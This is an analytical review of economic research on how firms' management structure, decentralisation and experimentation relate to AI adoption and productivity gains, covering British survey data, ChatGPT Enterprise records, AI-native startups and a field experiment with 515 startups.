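Even with a perfect measure of flatness, the study would not show that flatness matters differently for AI than for IT. Wang and colleagues used 111 groups of technical jobs to create a pool of IT workers who did not work on AI, but they did not create a flat or lean version of that pool. When they added the IT pool as a control, the coefficient on the flat AI pool fell from 0.007 to 0.004 but stayed significant.

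That control addresses the worry that companies with many AI recruits also hire IT workers from IT-intensive firms. It does not show whether an ordinary database administrator or network engineer from a flat firm is also worth more than one from a hierarchical firm. If so, flat firms would be better sources of technical staff in general. The earlier IT studies that the paper cites do not answer this question, because they did not test the role of standardised sources either.

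The job records would have allowed the comparison. The researchers had already identified the IT workers, followed their moves and measured how flat many firms were. They would have needed to add a flat pool for IT and test whether its coefficient differs from the one for AI.

These estimates may be too imprecise to show a clear difference. The coefficient of 0.004 has a standard error of 0.002. If the estimate for IT were independent and equally precise, the difference between the two would have a standard error of about 0.0028. For that difference to be significant, the IT coefficient would have to be below about −0.002, which would mean that IT workers from flatter firms bring lower productivity.

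Research on IT workers has tested one feature of good sources, their diversity. Jin found that companies sold about 1% more for each standard deviation increase in the diversity of the network from which they hired IT workers. The gain was 2.2% in information-intensive industries such as finance and health care, and a statistically insignificant 0.6% in others. Companies with more diverse networks also changed their mix of IT skills more over five years.

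This makes IT knowledge seem less like a set of standard procedures than Wang and colleagues suggest. But Jin says technical knowledge is likely to be fairly standard across firms and easier to acquire than organisational knowledge, which supports part of their contrast.

### The firm that hires

Wang and colleagues advise companies that want to benefit from AI recruits to flatten their own hierarchies and give employees more freedom to experiment. Their evidence does not cover this advice, because the flat and lean pools describe the firms that the recruits left, not the company they joined. A bank with ten layers of management could have a high flat pool if its recruits came from flat firms.

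The difference matters because an organisational complement is a feature of the firm that uses the technology. Workers trained in flat firms may be adaptable enough to succeed even in a rigid hierarchy, in which case the bank could get the benefits of flatness by hiring them, without changing its structure. Or they may be useful only where they can go on working as they did before, in which case the bank would gain nothing without reorganising. The study's estimates fit both possibilities.

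The same job records could help to separate these. They include the hiring companies' own employees, so a researcher could count the levels of hierarchy in each company. In the simplest regression, doubling a company's AI workforce was associated with about 1% more sales. The researcher could test whether that figure is higher in companies with fewer levels, controlling for company size. Studying decision rights would require other data, because a job title seldom shows what its holder may decide.

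## Which established firms adopted AI, 2020 to 2026

Unlike Wang and colleagues' study, *More than just plug and play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) covers firms that use AI and compares AI with older technologies. The researchers scored how British firms were managed in 2020 and checked which of them used AI, or any of four other technologies, in 2023. The results don't show which firms gained from AI.

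### Five technologies in the same survey

The data come from an Office for National Statistics survey of firms with at least ten employees, excluding farming, finance and the public sector. Its management questions cover four areas: continuous improvement (how a firm deals with problems), performance indicators, targets, and employment practices such as promotion and training. Coyle and colleagues averaged the answers into a score from 0 to 1, much like the score for structured practices in American factories. The mean score was 0.59, with a standard deviation of 0.163.

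The 2023 survey was the first to ask about AI, and it gave chatbots as an example. Of the 7,525 firms the researchers matched to the 2020 survey, 8.6% used AI, 9.2% had only tested it and 18.5% had not tried it but thought it applicable. Half said AI did not apply to their business, and the rest did not know. The main analysis compares the users with the firms that thought AI applicable but had not tried it. Across both groups, 1,292 firms had complete data, and just under a third of them used AI.

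The researchers estimated

Pr(AI = 1) = β₀ + β₁M + controls,

where M is the 2020 management score and the fullest set of controls covers labour productivity, foreign ownership, size, industry, age and region. Their estimates of β₁ run from 0.24 to 0.27. Taking 0.263, a firm one standard deviation above average on management was 4.3 percentage points more likely to use AI (0.263 × 0.163), or about 36% likely instead of 32%. Because the score dates from 2020, AI that a firm adopted later cannot have raised it. But the survey did not ask when firms had started, and some may already have been using AI in 2020.

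If well-managed firms bought more technology of every kind, the management score should also predict use of the other four technologies. The table gives the coefficient on that score, and asterisks mark significance at the 5% level. The first column gives users as a share of the firms that either used the technology or thought it applicable but had not tried it.

| Technology | Share using it | Coefficient, leaving out "not applicable" | Coefficient, counting "not applicable" as non-users |
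|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 32% | 0.263* | 0.206* |
| Cloud computing | 93% | 0.115* | 0.299* |
| Robotics | 40% | −0.018 | 0.065 |
| Specialised software | 93% | 0.008 | 0.299* |
| Specialised equipment | 89% | 0.023 | 0.163* |

Coyle and colleagues conclude from the middle column that AI needs structured management in a way that robotics, software and equipment do not. If the estimates are independent, the AI coefficient is 2.5 to 2.9 standard errors above the coefficients for those three technologies, but only 1.6 above the one for cloud computing.

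The comparison with cloud computing also depends on whether differences are measured in percentage points or relative to the share of firms without each technology. Firms whose management scored one standard deviation higher were 4.3 percentage points more likely to use AI and 1.9 points more likely to use cloud computing. But 68% of the firms lacked AI and only 7% lacked cloud computing, so better management was associated with a 6% smaller share of firms without AI and a share without cloud computing that was smaller by about a quarter. Coyle and colleagues acknowledge that cloud computing may have hit a ceiling, because almost every firm that could use it already did.

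The last column, which counts firms that answered "not applicable" as non-users, is harder to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion. In it, the score predicts use of cloud computing and specialised software at least as strongly as it predicts use of AI. Coyle and colleagues leave these firms out because a firm with no use for a technology has not decided against it. That makes sense for a window cleaner with no use for robots. But a badly managed firm might also answer "not applicable" because nobody there had looked into the technology, and leaving it out would hide part of management's effect on adoption.

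Robotics is a better comparison because its use was far from universal. The AI coefficient is about 2.6 standard errors larger than the robotics coefficient in both columns, so structured management probably mattered more for adopting AI than for adopting robots. The survey doesn't show that it mattered more for AI than for cloud computing or specialised software, which are closer to the earlier IT that the claim is about.

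AI was also much newer than the other technologies. Cloud computing had been on sale since 2002, so firms could learn from suppliers and from one another. Good management may help with any technology while it is new and matter less once everybody knows how to use it. Research on earlier IT gives this some support. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 study by Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, who found that management practices explained most of American firms' lead over European ones in IT investment, and in the returns to it, in the 1990s and 2000s. AI is no longer as new as it was at the time of the British survey. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) reports that the share of EU enterprises using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025.

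### Indicators, targets and pilots

Coyle and colleagues also tested each part of the management score in a separate regression. The coefficients were 0.219 for performance indicators, 0.165 for targets, 0.096 for continuous improvement and 0.083 for employment practices. The coefficient for targets was significant at the 1% level and the coefficient for performance indicators only at the 10% level. The other two were not significant.

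Coyle and colleagues suggest that AI needs this kind of monitoring because its accuracy can fall as conditions change and departments need an agreed way to judge whether its output is useful. For example, a supermarket that already tracks how much bread it throws away each day can quickly tell whether a new forecast is helping. They also mention that firms that watch their workers closely may want AI in order to watch them more closely.

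Continuous improvement may still matter, because its estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from the estimates for indicators and targets. When the researchers used 2023 management scores and a larger sample of 3,698 firms, continuous improvement had the largest coefficient of the four (0.247) and was highly significant. They suspect that AI had by then changed how some firms worked. That is possible, but the link may also have gone undetected in the smaller sample. The indicator estimate fell to 0.137 and lost significance when the researchers controlled for how many kinds of data analysis a firm used, while the result for targets held up.

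The management score seems to predict which firms try AI, but not which of them move from testing it to using it. Its coefficient rose to 0.340 when Coyle and colleagues grouped firms testing AI with those using it. When they compared users with testers directly, the coefficient was −0.146 and not significant. The survey had no questions about how firms ran these tests, so it does not measure experimentation.

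### Product decisions at headquarters

The survey asked firms with several sites which decisions they made only at headquarters. The answers directly measure decision rights, but not management layers. Among 574 such firms, those that decided on new products only at headquarters were 5.6 percentage points less likely to use AI than those whose sites could make these decisions, after controlling for management score and other factors.

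Adoption was 5.2 points lower in firms with centralised hiring, nearly as large a gap as for product decisions, but the estimate was too imprecise to be significant. For investment, where "centralised" meant that a site needed approval for any purchase above £1,000, the gap was only 1.3 points and also not significant. In a larger sample of 1,558 firms, using 2023 data throughout, the gaps were 4.3 points for products and 1.8 for hiring, and again only the product gap was significant. So there is moderately good evidence that firms with decentralised product decisions adopted AI more often, and little evidence about other kinds of decision.

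Coyle and colleagues found that firms with centralised product decisions were 7.9 points less likely to use robots. This gap was larger than the one for AI, although with only 382 firms it was significant only at the 10% level. The result does not fit their suggestion that people close to the work are better at finding uses for AI, whereas headquarters can judge a robot on clear financial criteria. If local knowledge explains the gap for AI, it probably matters for robots as well. Centralised product decisions had no significant link with cloud computing, software or equipment, but nearly every firm already had those, so there was little room for a gap to appear.

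The sites may also do different things. A company that owns a brewery, a hotel and a garden centre is probably more likely than a chain of identical shoe shops to let each site choose its own products. It also has three different kinds of business in which somebody might find a use for AI, and the survey counts the whole company as a user if any of them does. Coyle and colleagues raise a similar possibility about franchises, and add that strong competition could push a firm both to decentralise and to adopt AI. They describe their evidence on decentralisation as tentative.

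In Labro, Lang and Omartian's study of predictive analytics, plant managers lost authority mainly over staffing and marketing, not product development, so their finding may conflict with this result less than it seems to. The order of events could also matter, since companies with independent sites might find uses for AI first, and headquarters might take over some decisions once it has the data.

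### Large companies and their overheads

Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI. In spring 2026, the US Census Bureau found that about 20% of American firms had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 35% of firms with at least 250 employees (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*).

Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, found the same among American public companies. They matched company accounts to customer records for ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of ChatGPT that an organisation buys and administers centrally. All five researchers were affiliated with OpenAI, which sells the product, or worked for it as paid contractors. These ties gave them better records than a survey could provide, but OpenAI has an interest in how people see its customers, and outsiders cannot easily check the results.

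| Median in 2024 | ChatGPT Enterprise customers | Other public companies |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 2,934 | 424 |
| Revenue | $2,275 million | $210 million |
| Research and development | $113 million | $10 million |

The "other" companies are those the researchers could not match to an OpenAI account, and some of them surely used AI from another supplier. The table therefore compares buyers of one product with all the other companies, and that product may appeal especially to large organisations.

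Companies that had spent more per employee on selling, general and administrative expenses by 2021 were also more likely to become OpenAI customers in 2024 or 2025. The researchers added up this spending over time, giving less weight to older spending. Companies with twice as much spending per employee were 1.4 percentage points more likely to adopt, after controlling for size, industry and finances. The link was half as strong and not statistically significant outside technology and other research-intensive sectors. The percentage-point estimates are probably too low, because OpenAI allowed only a random sample of its customers into the analysis to protect commercial information.

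Chatterji and colleagues treat overheads as a measure of organisational capability, but high overheads could equally reflect advertising, or a large head office with many managers. Removing management layers would cut a company's overheads, so the result is no evidence that AI suits flat firms, and it doesn't show that AI suits firms with many layers either, because nobody counted them.

Past spending on research was also associated with AI adoption, both in the full sample and outside the research-intensive sectors. In Britain, however, Coyle and colleagues found that firms that did research and development in 2021, or planned to, were 11 to 12 percentage points less likely to use AI in 2023. The British measure may be a poor guide, because it is a yes-or-no answer from a few hundred mostly medium-sized firms and does not distinguish a firm with one part-time researcher from a drugs company.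 Even so, the conflicting results make it hard to say that research-intensive firms in general adopted AI first.

Firm size mattered much less within the British sample. Firms with at least 250 employees made up 13.1% of AI users and 11.9% of firms that had not tried it. The smallest firms, with 10 to 19 employees, made up 17.5% of users and 12.9% of firms that had not tried it. This may be because managers of small firms more often say AI does not apply to them, which would remove these firms from the sample. Where managers did see a use for AI, small firms appear to have adopted it about as readily as large ones.

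Among ChatGPT Enterprise customers, larger organisations also had a smaller share of employees using it each week, but their active users each sent about as many messages as those in smaller ones. A yes-or-no measure of adoption does not capture such differences, or how heavily people use the technology. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the top 10% of organisations by usage generated 8.3 times as much output per active user as typical ones.

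In the records, managers and directors made up about 24% of weekly users at the average organisation six months after adoption, executives 10%, and early-career workers and trainees 7%. Early-career users sent the most messages, eight or nine more a week than the average user in the same organisation. The researchers did not know how many people held each kind of job, so they could not tell whether managers were more likely than their staff to use AI. Using ChatGPT to draft a report also does not necessarily give a trainee any authority over what goes in it.

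### Annual reports of the largest companies

Yu and colleagues tried to separate serious use of AI from trials and publicity. They had a language model, GPT-5-mini, score each company in the S&P 500 share index from 1 (no sign of use) to 5 (AI deeply embedded across the business), based on the paragraphs about AI in the annual report it must file with the American regulator. In 2025, 21% of companies scored 4 or 5, up from 5% in 2022. About two-thirds of these were technology companies.

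The scores agree fairly well with other data on which industries use AI most, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.87. They are less reliable for individual companies, because they depend on what a company chooses to write. Apple scored 1 in every year from 2016 to 2025, although it presented AI features to developers in June 2025.

Technology companies with the top score had about three times as many employees as those with the lowest. Outside technology, companies with scores of 3 and 4 were 36% and 48% larger than those with a score of 1, but companies with a score of 5 were not significantly larger. These averages cover ten years and don't control for the year. The researchers also compared each company with itself over time. Technology companies employed about 44% more people when they scored 5 than when they scored 1. The researchers think this is because larger firms adopt AI earlier, but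 the comparison shows that headcount and AI use grew together, which doesn't establish that large companies adopted before small ones.

### Encouragement from employers

In early 2026, Bick and colleagues surveyed workers instead of firms, about 3,000 in each of seven countries. They found that 43% of workers in the United States used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% in the six European countries. Differences in the mix of jobs, industries, firm sizes and workers accounted for 55% of the gap.

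Management appears to explain some of the rest. Countries whose firms scored higher in an international survey of management also had higher AI use. Within countries, workers who described better personnel management at their firms were more likely to use AI, even after the researchers controlled for differences between workers and between firms. The better-managed firms more often encouraged staff to use AI, gave them tools and offered training. Encouragement and tools strongly predicted use, but training did not. When the researchers added encouragement to the calculation, it accounted for nearly all of the gap in AI use between Europe and America.

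That calculation does not show that encouragement causes use. Employers may start encouraging AI because staff already use it, and workers who use AI are probably more likely to notice and remember the encouragement. The finding on personnel management also differs from the results of the other surveys. Employment practices had no significant link with AI adoption in Britain in 2023, and American factories with more people-focused practices used slightly less AI. This may be partly because workers can start using a chatbot without the firm reorganising anything, whereas installing a camera that inspects parts requires a decision from management.

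None of these questions covered an older technology, so Bick and colleagues cannot say whether encouragement matters more for AI than it did for email or spreadsheets. Their results do suggest that management can guide the adoption of AI while workers choose their own uses for it. Those workers may still depend on their employer to buy the tools and make clear that using them is allowed.

### Gains after adoption

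The firms that adopt AI first may not gain the most from it. A well-managed company may hear about AI early and try it at little cost, even though a badly managed rival would have gained more from the same software. A test of firms' performance could settle this, but Coyle and colleagues leave it to future work.

The evidence on gains in 2026 is mixed. Outside the technology sector, Yu and colleagues found that profit margins were 2.7 percentage points lower at companies piloting AI than at those showing no sign of using it, and 12.6 points higher at those where AI was deeply embedded. They call this a J-curve, although it plots margins against levels of adoption rather than time. The 12.6-point figure is based on very few companies, and profitable companies can more easily afford to invest in AI. Revenue per employee, their measure of productivity, did not rise with AI use.

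Bick and colleagues found that European industries with 10 percentage points more AI adoption had 2 to 5 points more cumulative productivity growth over periods ending in 2024. They found no clear link in 2015 to 2019, before generative AI, which makes it less likely that AI simply spread in industries that were already growing faster. They stress that the link may still not be causal. Industry averages also cannot show which kinds of firm gained.

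*From the firm- to the application-level* lists two firm-level studies that compare gains by firm size. In the first, which covers European and American firms from 2019 to 2024, AI raised labour productivity by about 4%, mostly in large firms. In the second, Babina and colleagues studied American firms from 2010 to 2018 and found that those that invested in AI grew faster, mainly by creating new products, with the growth concentrated in larger firms. These results count against the idea that AI favours small firms, though it could still favour flat or decentralised ones.

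## Startups built around generative AI, 2020 to 2026

Large companies lead in most surveys of AI adoption, but startups that depend on generative AI tend to be small and have few levels of seniority, even compared with other startups. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, call a firm "AI-native" if its founders built it around what AI can do. These firms look like the flat organisations that AI is supposed to suit. But a startup may be flat only because it has few employees, and it may have few employees because its product does work that staff would otherwise do.

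### AI-native startups and their peers

Kim and Koning's first sample comes from Y Combinator, a programme that invests in very young companies and trains their founders. According to Buteau's summary of the research, *The Rise of the AI-Native Firm*, 2,891 startups took part between early 2020 and late 2024, and Kim and Koning counted 990 of them as AI-native because those startups had tagged themselves as AI. Some may have chosen the tag to please investors.

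The second sample covers American startups in PitchBook, a database of venture capital deals, that closed their first financing between 2020 and 2024. The researchers used an algorithm to identify AI startups from their descriptions. It makes a fair number of mistakes, since it would rank an AI startup above a non-AI startup only about 81% of the time.

The researchers matched both samples to January 2025 employment records from Revelio Labs, whose data Wang and colleagues also used. They compared startups in the same industry and cohort. For example, they would compare an AI startup that makes billing software and joined Y Combinator in summer 2022 only with similar startups from that cohort.

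HRD's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports that Y Combinator's AI startups averaged about 13 workers and its other startups 42, a gap of 69%. Among startups in the same industry and cohort, the gap was 25%. The unadjusted gap was probably larger because many AI startups were younger and had had less time to hire. In the PitchBook sample, the gap was only 12%.

The main differences in the Y Combinator sample were:

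| | AI-native startups compared with their peers |
|---|---|
| Number of employees | 25% lower |
| Levels of seniority | 0.5 fewer |
| Managers' share of staff | 15% lower |
| Entry-level workers' share | 15% lower (about 4 percentage points) |
| Senior workers' share | 20% higher |
| Engineers' share | 13% higher (5 percentage points) |

AI-native startups had valuations comparable to those of other startups but fewer employees, so they were worth more per employee. Kim and Koning take this to mean that each employee created more value, but a valuation reflects what investors think a company will be worth, and investors have been keen on AI. HRD reports that valuations per employee were 76% higher in the PitchBook sample. A startup with the same valuation as its peers and 12% fewer staff would have a valuation per employee only 14% higher. If the 12% and 76% figures cover similar firms,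 most of the 76% comes from higher valuations rather than smaller teams.

The startups also differed in ways that have little to do with AI. The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* reports that their staff were more likely to have attended elite universities and to live in Silicon Valley. Kim and Koning describe their findings as correlations.

### AI tools for staff and AI inside the product

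Kim and Koning suggest that AI could change a startup's organisation in two ways. In the process channel, staff use AI to do their work differently, as when a programmer asks a chatbot to write a function. In the product channel, AI is part of what the firm sells and does work that the firm's staff would otherwise have done.

Gamma, which sells presentation software, is an example of the product channel. A design agency needs more designers as it wins more clients, and then managers to coordinate them. Gamma's customers instead describe what they want and revise the slides with the software. Buteau says Gamma serves millions of users with about 30 employees.

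Kim and Koning found little sign of the process channel, which is more relevant to the claim that flatness raises the return to AI. If employees can ask a chatbot instead of their manager, a bank or a factory might gain more from AI by removing a layer of management. AI-native startups named tools such as ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot in their job adverts 2.6 times as often as other startups, but naming these tools did not predict a smaller or flatter firm.

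The product channel fits the data better. Startups that built AI into their products had about 10 fewer employees than comparable firms, according to HRD. The differences were largest in services such as tutoring and customer support, where AI-native firms were about 70% smaller than their peers and had nearly one fewer level of hierarchy.

In the product channel, however, a firm may be flat because it has less work to supervise. A tutoring company whose software teaches the pupils doesn't need a head of tutors, but that is no reason for a company with 500 human tutors to remove their managers. Flatness complements AI only if removing a layer of management helps an AI-native firm more than it helps another firm of the same size. Kim and Koning compared the valuations of AI-native firms with those of other firms, which doesn't show whether flatter AI-native firms did better than those with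 more layers.

The weak result for the process channel is not conclusive either. Job adverts are a poor record of what staff use, because a startup whose programmers all use Copilot may never mention it in an advert. Such errors usually make a real relationship look weaker. The tools have also improved since the employment data were collected in January 2025. In *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, Nielsen says AI became the main way to write software in the last week of 2025.

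### Fewer people, fewer levels

Small size could explain much of the difference in hierarchy, because Kim and Koning's measure counts how many of seven seniority levels a firm's employees occupy. A firm with three employees can occupy at most three. Suppose every employee is equally likely to be at any of the seven levels, whether or not the firm uses AI. A firm with n employees will then occupy, on average,

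7 × (1 − (6/7)ⁿ)

levels. If the AI-native firm is always 25% smaller and differs in no other way, the expected gaps are:

| Employees in the other startup | Employees in the AI-native startup | Gap in levels |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 0.7 |
| 12 | 9 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.4 |
| 40 | 30 | 0.1 |

Size alone could explain the whole half-level gap among startups with about a dozen employees, but it would explain much less among startups with 40. Real firms, however, have fewer people at some levels than at others, which would make the gap larger than the table suggests.

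A firm can also lose a level of seniority without losing a layer of management. If a founder directly supervises a senior engineer and a trainee, the firm has three levels of seniority but only two layers. Without the trainee, it has two levels of seniority and still has two layers. Since AI-native startups employ fewer entry-level workers, some of their apparent flatness may come from having fewer junior roles rather than fewer layers of management.

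The share of managers is a better guide because it does not rise automatically with headcount. A 15% lower share means about 18% more employees per manager. That is consistent with a flatter structure, though founders of very small firms often supervise everyone themselves and may not need other managers yet. Comparing AI-native startups with other startups that have the same number of employees would show how much of the difference remains, but not who makes the decisions.

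The shortage of entry-level jobs fits one version of Xu and colleagues' model, in which AI does the work and employees check it, so the firm needs people who know more. The shortage seems at odds with the finding that early-career workers send the most messages in organisations that use ChatGPT Enterprise, but a junior employee may gain a lot from AI even if a new firm has less reason to hire one.

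### Jobs at startups founded before ChatGPT

Startups founded before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 offer another way to study the process channel, because their founders could not have planned around it. Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, followed 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021. They used the jobs each startup's employees held just before the release to calculate what share of its tasks generative AI could affect. They compared how employment changed at startups with higher and lower shares.

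Employment fell by 8% at startups whose tasks were all exposed to AI, relative to startups with no exposure. The fall came within two quarters, and employment in the two groups had not been diverging beforehand. Most of the job losses were among junior employees and people who carried out plans made by others.

But the average startup was only 31% exposed, which implies a fall in employment of about 2.5%, or roughly a quarter of one job in a firm with 11 employees. Gupta and colleagues also found that startups switching to AI products did not explain their result. So AI seems to have reduced employment by changing how staff work, but by much less than the 25% gap between AI-native startups and their peers at Y Combinator, which Kim and Koning attribute mainly to AI products.

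The more exposed startups also appear to have produced more. Their contributions to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, rose by 64%, and they were 20% more likely to reach the top quarter for sales. If the 64% also compares full exposure with none, a startup with 10 percentage points more exposure contributed about 6% more. Code is an imperfect measure of output because AI can write a lot of code that nobody needs. The researchers could match only a fifth of the startups to GitHub and under half to sales records.

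In the industries and states most exposed to generative AI, the number of new startups rose by 6%, while the average startup became 4% smaller. Jobs at new firms roughly offset job losses at existing ones. This is decentralisation in one of Goldfarb's senses, since more firms shared the work, but these figures don't show whether employees in those firms made more of their own decisions.

Gupta and colleagues found that managers and senior staff made up a share of employment 0.5 percentage points higher in the more exposed markets, whereas Kim and Koning found a smaller share of managers in AI-native firms. The two findings may be compatible, because Gupta and colleagues count managers together with other senior staff, and Kim and Koning also found more senior workers. The share of managers can also rise without any change in the layers of management. If a firm with two managers and ten other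 employees dismisses two juniors, the managers' share rises from 17% to 20%.

### An experiment in looking for uses

Founders who are given AI tools do not necessarily know where in their startup to use them. Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning call this the mapping problem. They tested a remedy in *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), a field experiment with 515 startups around the world. It ran in autumn 2025 as part of an online programme at INSEAD, a business school. The median startup had a team of four.

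Nielsen shows why it can matter where a firm uses AI. If a job has ten equally long steps, doubling the speed of one saves only 5% of the total time. To save more, the firm has to change several steps together. FazeShift, which automates the collection of unpaid bills, looked at an eight-step process in which clerks moved data between spreadsheets, accounting software, bank websites and email. It had AI carry out the whole sequence and left the exceptions to people.

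Buteau reports in *AI Adoption Fails When Firms Cannot Map It to Work* that all the startups received about $25,000 in credits and tools and three hours of technical training a week. The experiment varied only the content of an additional one-hour weekly workshop. Founders of the 260 control startups learned standard methods such as describing their ideal customer and testing ideas cheaply. Founders of the 255 treated startups studied how other firms had reorganised around AI, with diagrams of the work before and after.

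In two of the cases, FazeShift and Gamma, one product manager could release features that once needed a team but had to add tests of the AI's output. Ryz Labs gave the same specification to several AI coding tools and built three versions of a product. It tested the best one with users, had AI rebuild it during the session in response to their comments, and tested it again. Ranger began by testing other companies' software by hand, then automated that work, which let it postpone raising money from investors.

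Kim, Kim and Koning (2025), in *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, had registered their plans when the programme began. Primary outcomes are the ones that researchers choose in advance as the main test:

| Outcome | Treated startups compared with control | Status in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI found | 44% more (8.8 against 6.1) | Primary |
| Having customers | 11 percentage points more likely | Part of a primary index |
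| Tasks completed | 12% more | Secondary |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high | Secondary |
| Outside capital sought | 39.5% less | Secondary |
| Demand for labour | No change | Secondary |

The third primary outcome was whether a startup was still operating six months after the programme. The March 2026 paper came out too early to include this result.

Founders were assigned to workshops at random, so the treated startups' better results cannot come from having had better founders to begin with, except by chance. The researchers also balanced the groups by continent, earlier progress and the number of uses of AI each startup already had. This makes the trial stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the comparisons between AI-native startups and others.

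### Doubled revenue and a few large successes

The result for customers is fairly precise. The rise of 11 percentage points was an 18% increase, so about 61% of control startups and 72% of treated ones had customers. With groups of this size, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, which puts the gain 2.7 standard errors from zero. Treated startups were also 4.7 points more likely to launch a product, but a similar rough calculation puts that gain little more than one standard error from zero.

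The doubling of revenue is harder to judge, because a few startups can greatly raise the average. Suppose 250 control startups earn an average of $4,000. If 250 treated startups earn the same, except for one that earns an extra $900,000, their average is $7,600, or 1.9 times as high. The actual gains were spread more widely than that, but they were largest at the 90th percentile and above. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one treated startup that went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme.

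The more the startups' revenues varied, the more likely chance would be to produce such a gap. In a simple comparison of averages, the gap would be 2.2 standard errors from zero if the standard deviation in each group were three times that group's average, but only 1.3 if it were five times the average. Capping extreme values can reduce this problem. Kim and colleagues planned to cap financial figures at the 90th and 95th percentiles, but in their plan they mention this in connection with checking that the two groups began alike.

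The median startup may have earned no revenue, with or without the treatment. *The Mapping Problem*, by thinkingaides, cites a chart in which 48.1% of control startups and 46.6% of treated ones had revenue. Only about a third had any at the start, so the chart probably shows a later date. If so, the treatment increased how much the successful startups earned rather than how many earned anything.

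The revenue figures came from founders' own weekly reports. Founders who had spent weeks hearing how AI transforms companies may have been keener to report success and quicker to describe something they did as a use of AI. Reviewers checked each reported use and removed duplicates, but according to thinkingaides they accepted one founder's use of AI to draft an accelerator application, which has little to do with running the business.

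Treated founders sought about $220,000 less from investors than control founders did. This result reflects their plans rather than their spending, so it does not show that they could build the same company with less money. Ranger's case had also taught them that a startup can earn money from services first and raise investment later, which a founder could do without using any AI. The estimate that each extra use of AI raised revenue by 26% is doubtful for the same reason, because it attributes the entire effect of the workshops to the extra uses.

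### What the workshops varied

The trial gives good evidence that founders who already have AI tools benefit from seeing how other firms have reorganised to use them. Knowing where to use AI seems to have mattered more than technical skill, since founders with technical backgrounds gained no more than others. By contrast, Gupta and colleagues found that startups whose founders could code cut the most jobs. The trial gave all founders technical training, which may have narrowed the gap between those with technical backgrounds and the rest.

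The trial did not vary how many layers of management a startup had or who made its decisions, and a team of four has little hierarchy to remove. The cases even suggest a reason for central authority in larger firms, because merging eight steps into one requires the power to change all eight. If those steps belong to sales, accounts and customer service, no single team can merge them.

The trial also cannot show how much experimentation raises the return to AI, because both groups learned about experimentation. The treated founders learned about experimenting with AI from the example of Ryz Labs' prototyping, and the control founders learned lean startup methods, which also involve prototypes and tests.

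Both groups had generative AI, and neither studied how to reorganise around older software. A workshop on rebuilding a company's work around ordinary databases and online payments might also have raised revenue. Researchers could test whether the mapping problem is worse for AI by offering that workshop to a third group and comparing its gains with those of the group that took the AI workshop.

Established companies also seem to keep finding uses for AI after they buy it. Chatterji and colleagues found that, among organisations that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025, the amount of text the system produced had grown nearly fourfold by March 2026. Longer answers to the same questions could account for part of that growth. But unlike a founder with three colleagues, an employee of a large company who finds a better use for AI usually has to persuade other departments to change their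 work.

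## Experimentation inside large organisations, 2023 to 2026

According to MIT Sloan, Thomas Kochan and colleagues argued in 2023 that generative AI is particularly well suited to "bottom-up" development, in which staff experiment and find their own uses for it. A hospital or law firm can easily let staff try a chatbot, but turning one person's discovery into a tool the whole organisation uses is harder.

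Suppose a lawyer spends 40 hours finding a reliable way to summarise contracts with AI, and this saves each of 200 colleagues half an hour. The firm saves 100 hours in return for those 40, but the lawyer personally saves only half an hour. Without credit for the work, the lawyer would do better to wait for somebody else to do it. The firm can fix this by offering time, pay or promotion, but somebody with authority over them has to agree.

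### 141 tools and three tools

Katherine Kellogg, Batia Wiesenfeld and Arvind Karunakaran followed two organisations for two years as their staff tried to build AI tools. MIT Sloan's *Why some organizations turn AI experiments into business value* (2026) describes the research. The researchers call the organisations NE Health, an academic medical centre, and LegalCo, a corporate law firm. Both gave staff a secure place to test AI, trained them and encouraged them to develop tools for the whole organisation. Teams at NE Health worked on discharge summaries that patients could understand, and teams at LegalCo worked on legal research.

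NE Health now has 141 organisation-wide tools in use, and LegalCo has three. More than 80% of the experts who took part at LegalCo eventually dropped out, usually by gradually doing less of the extra work rather than by refusing to help. That work included finding out what AI could do reliably, checking its output with other departments and revising the tools as the models changed.

The two organisations supported this work very differently:

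| | NE Health | LegalCo |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Continuing workshops, and technical experts for the most important projects | Initial training, with little afterwards |
| Putting tools into use | Formal risk screening and help with connecting tools to existing systems | Little comparable help |
| Careers | AI work counted in job duties, evaluations and promotions | Many participants said reviews and pay ignored it |

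NE Health also had shared guides for scoring AI output and forums where teams could compare what they had learned. So its staff ran the experiments but relied on central support and some standard procedures. A firm that wants more experimentation may therefore need to standardise how people test and approve tools, even if it lets them choose what to build.

It is harder to tell how much of the gap came from the support. MIT Sloan does not say how the researchers chose the two organisations. If they picked one because it was succeeding and the other because it was struggling, the gap would be larger than support normally produces. Even if support made no difference, the better-supported of two organisations would come out ahead about half the time. Early success may also have persuaded NE Health's leaders to offer more support.

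The researchers found no meaningful differences in readiness for AI, access to technology, regulation or how well AI suited the problems. But law firms often bill by the hour, so testing a tool can cost them revenue, while doctors at an academic medical centre can publish what they learn. LegalCo's difficulties may also be common in its industry. The Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession notes that law firms reportedly hold many AI licences but use them relatively little.

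The number of tools is also a poor measure of their value, since three research tools that every lawyer uses daily could be worth more than 141 that few people open. The participants' reasons for leaving are better evidence than the totals because they illustrate the incentive problem. They make it fairly plausible that staff will not keep experimenting indefinitely on top of their normal jobs.

The two cases cannot show which kind of support matters most, because NE Health provided every kind together. A hospital could find out by giving technical help to a random half of its departments, then giving credit towards promotion in half of the departments that got help and half of those that didn't.

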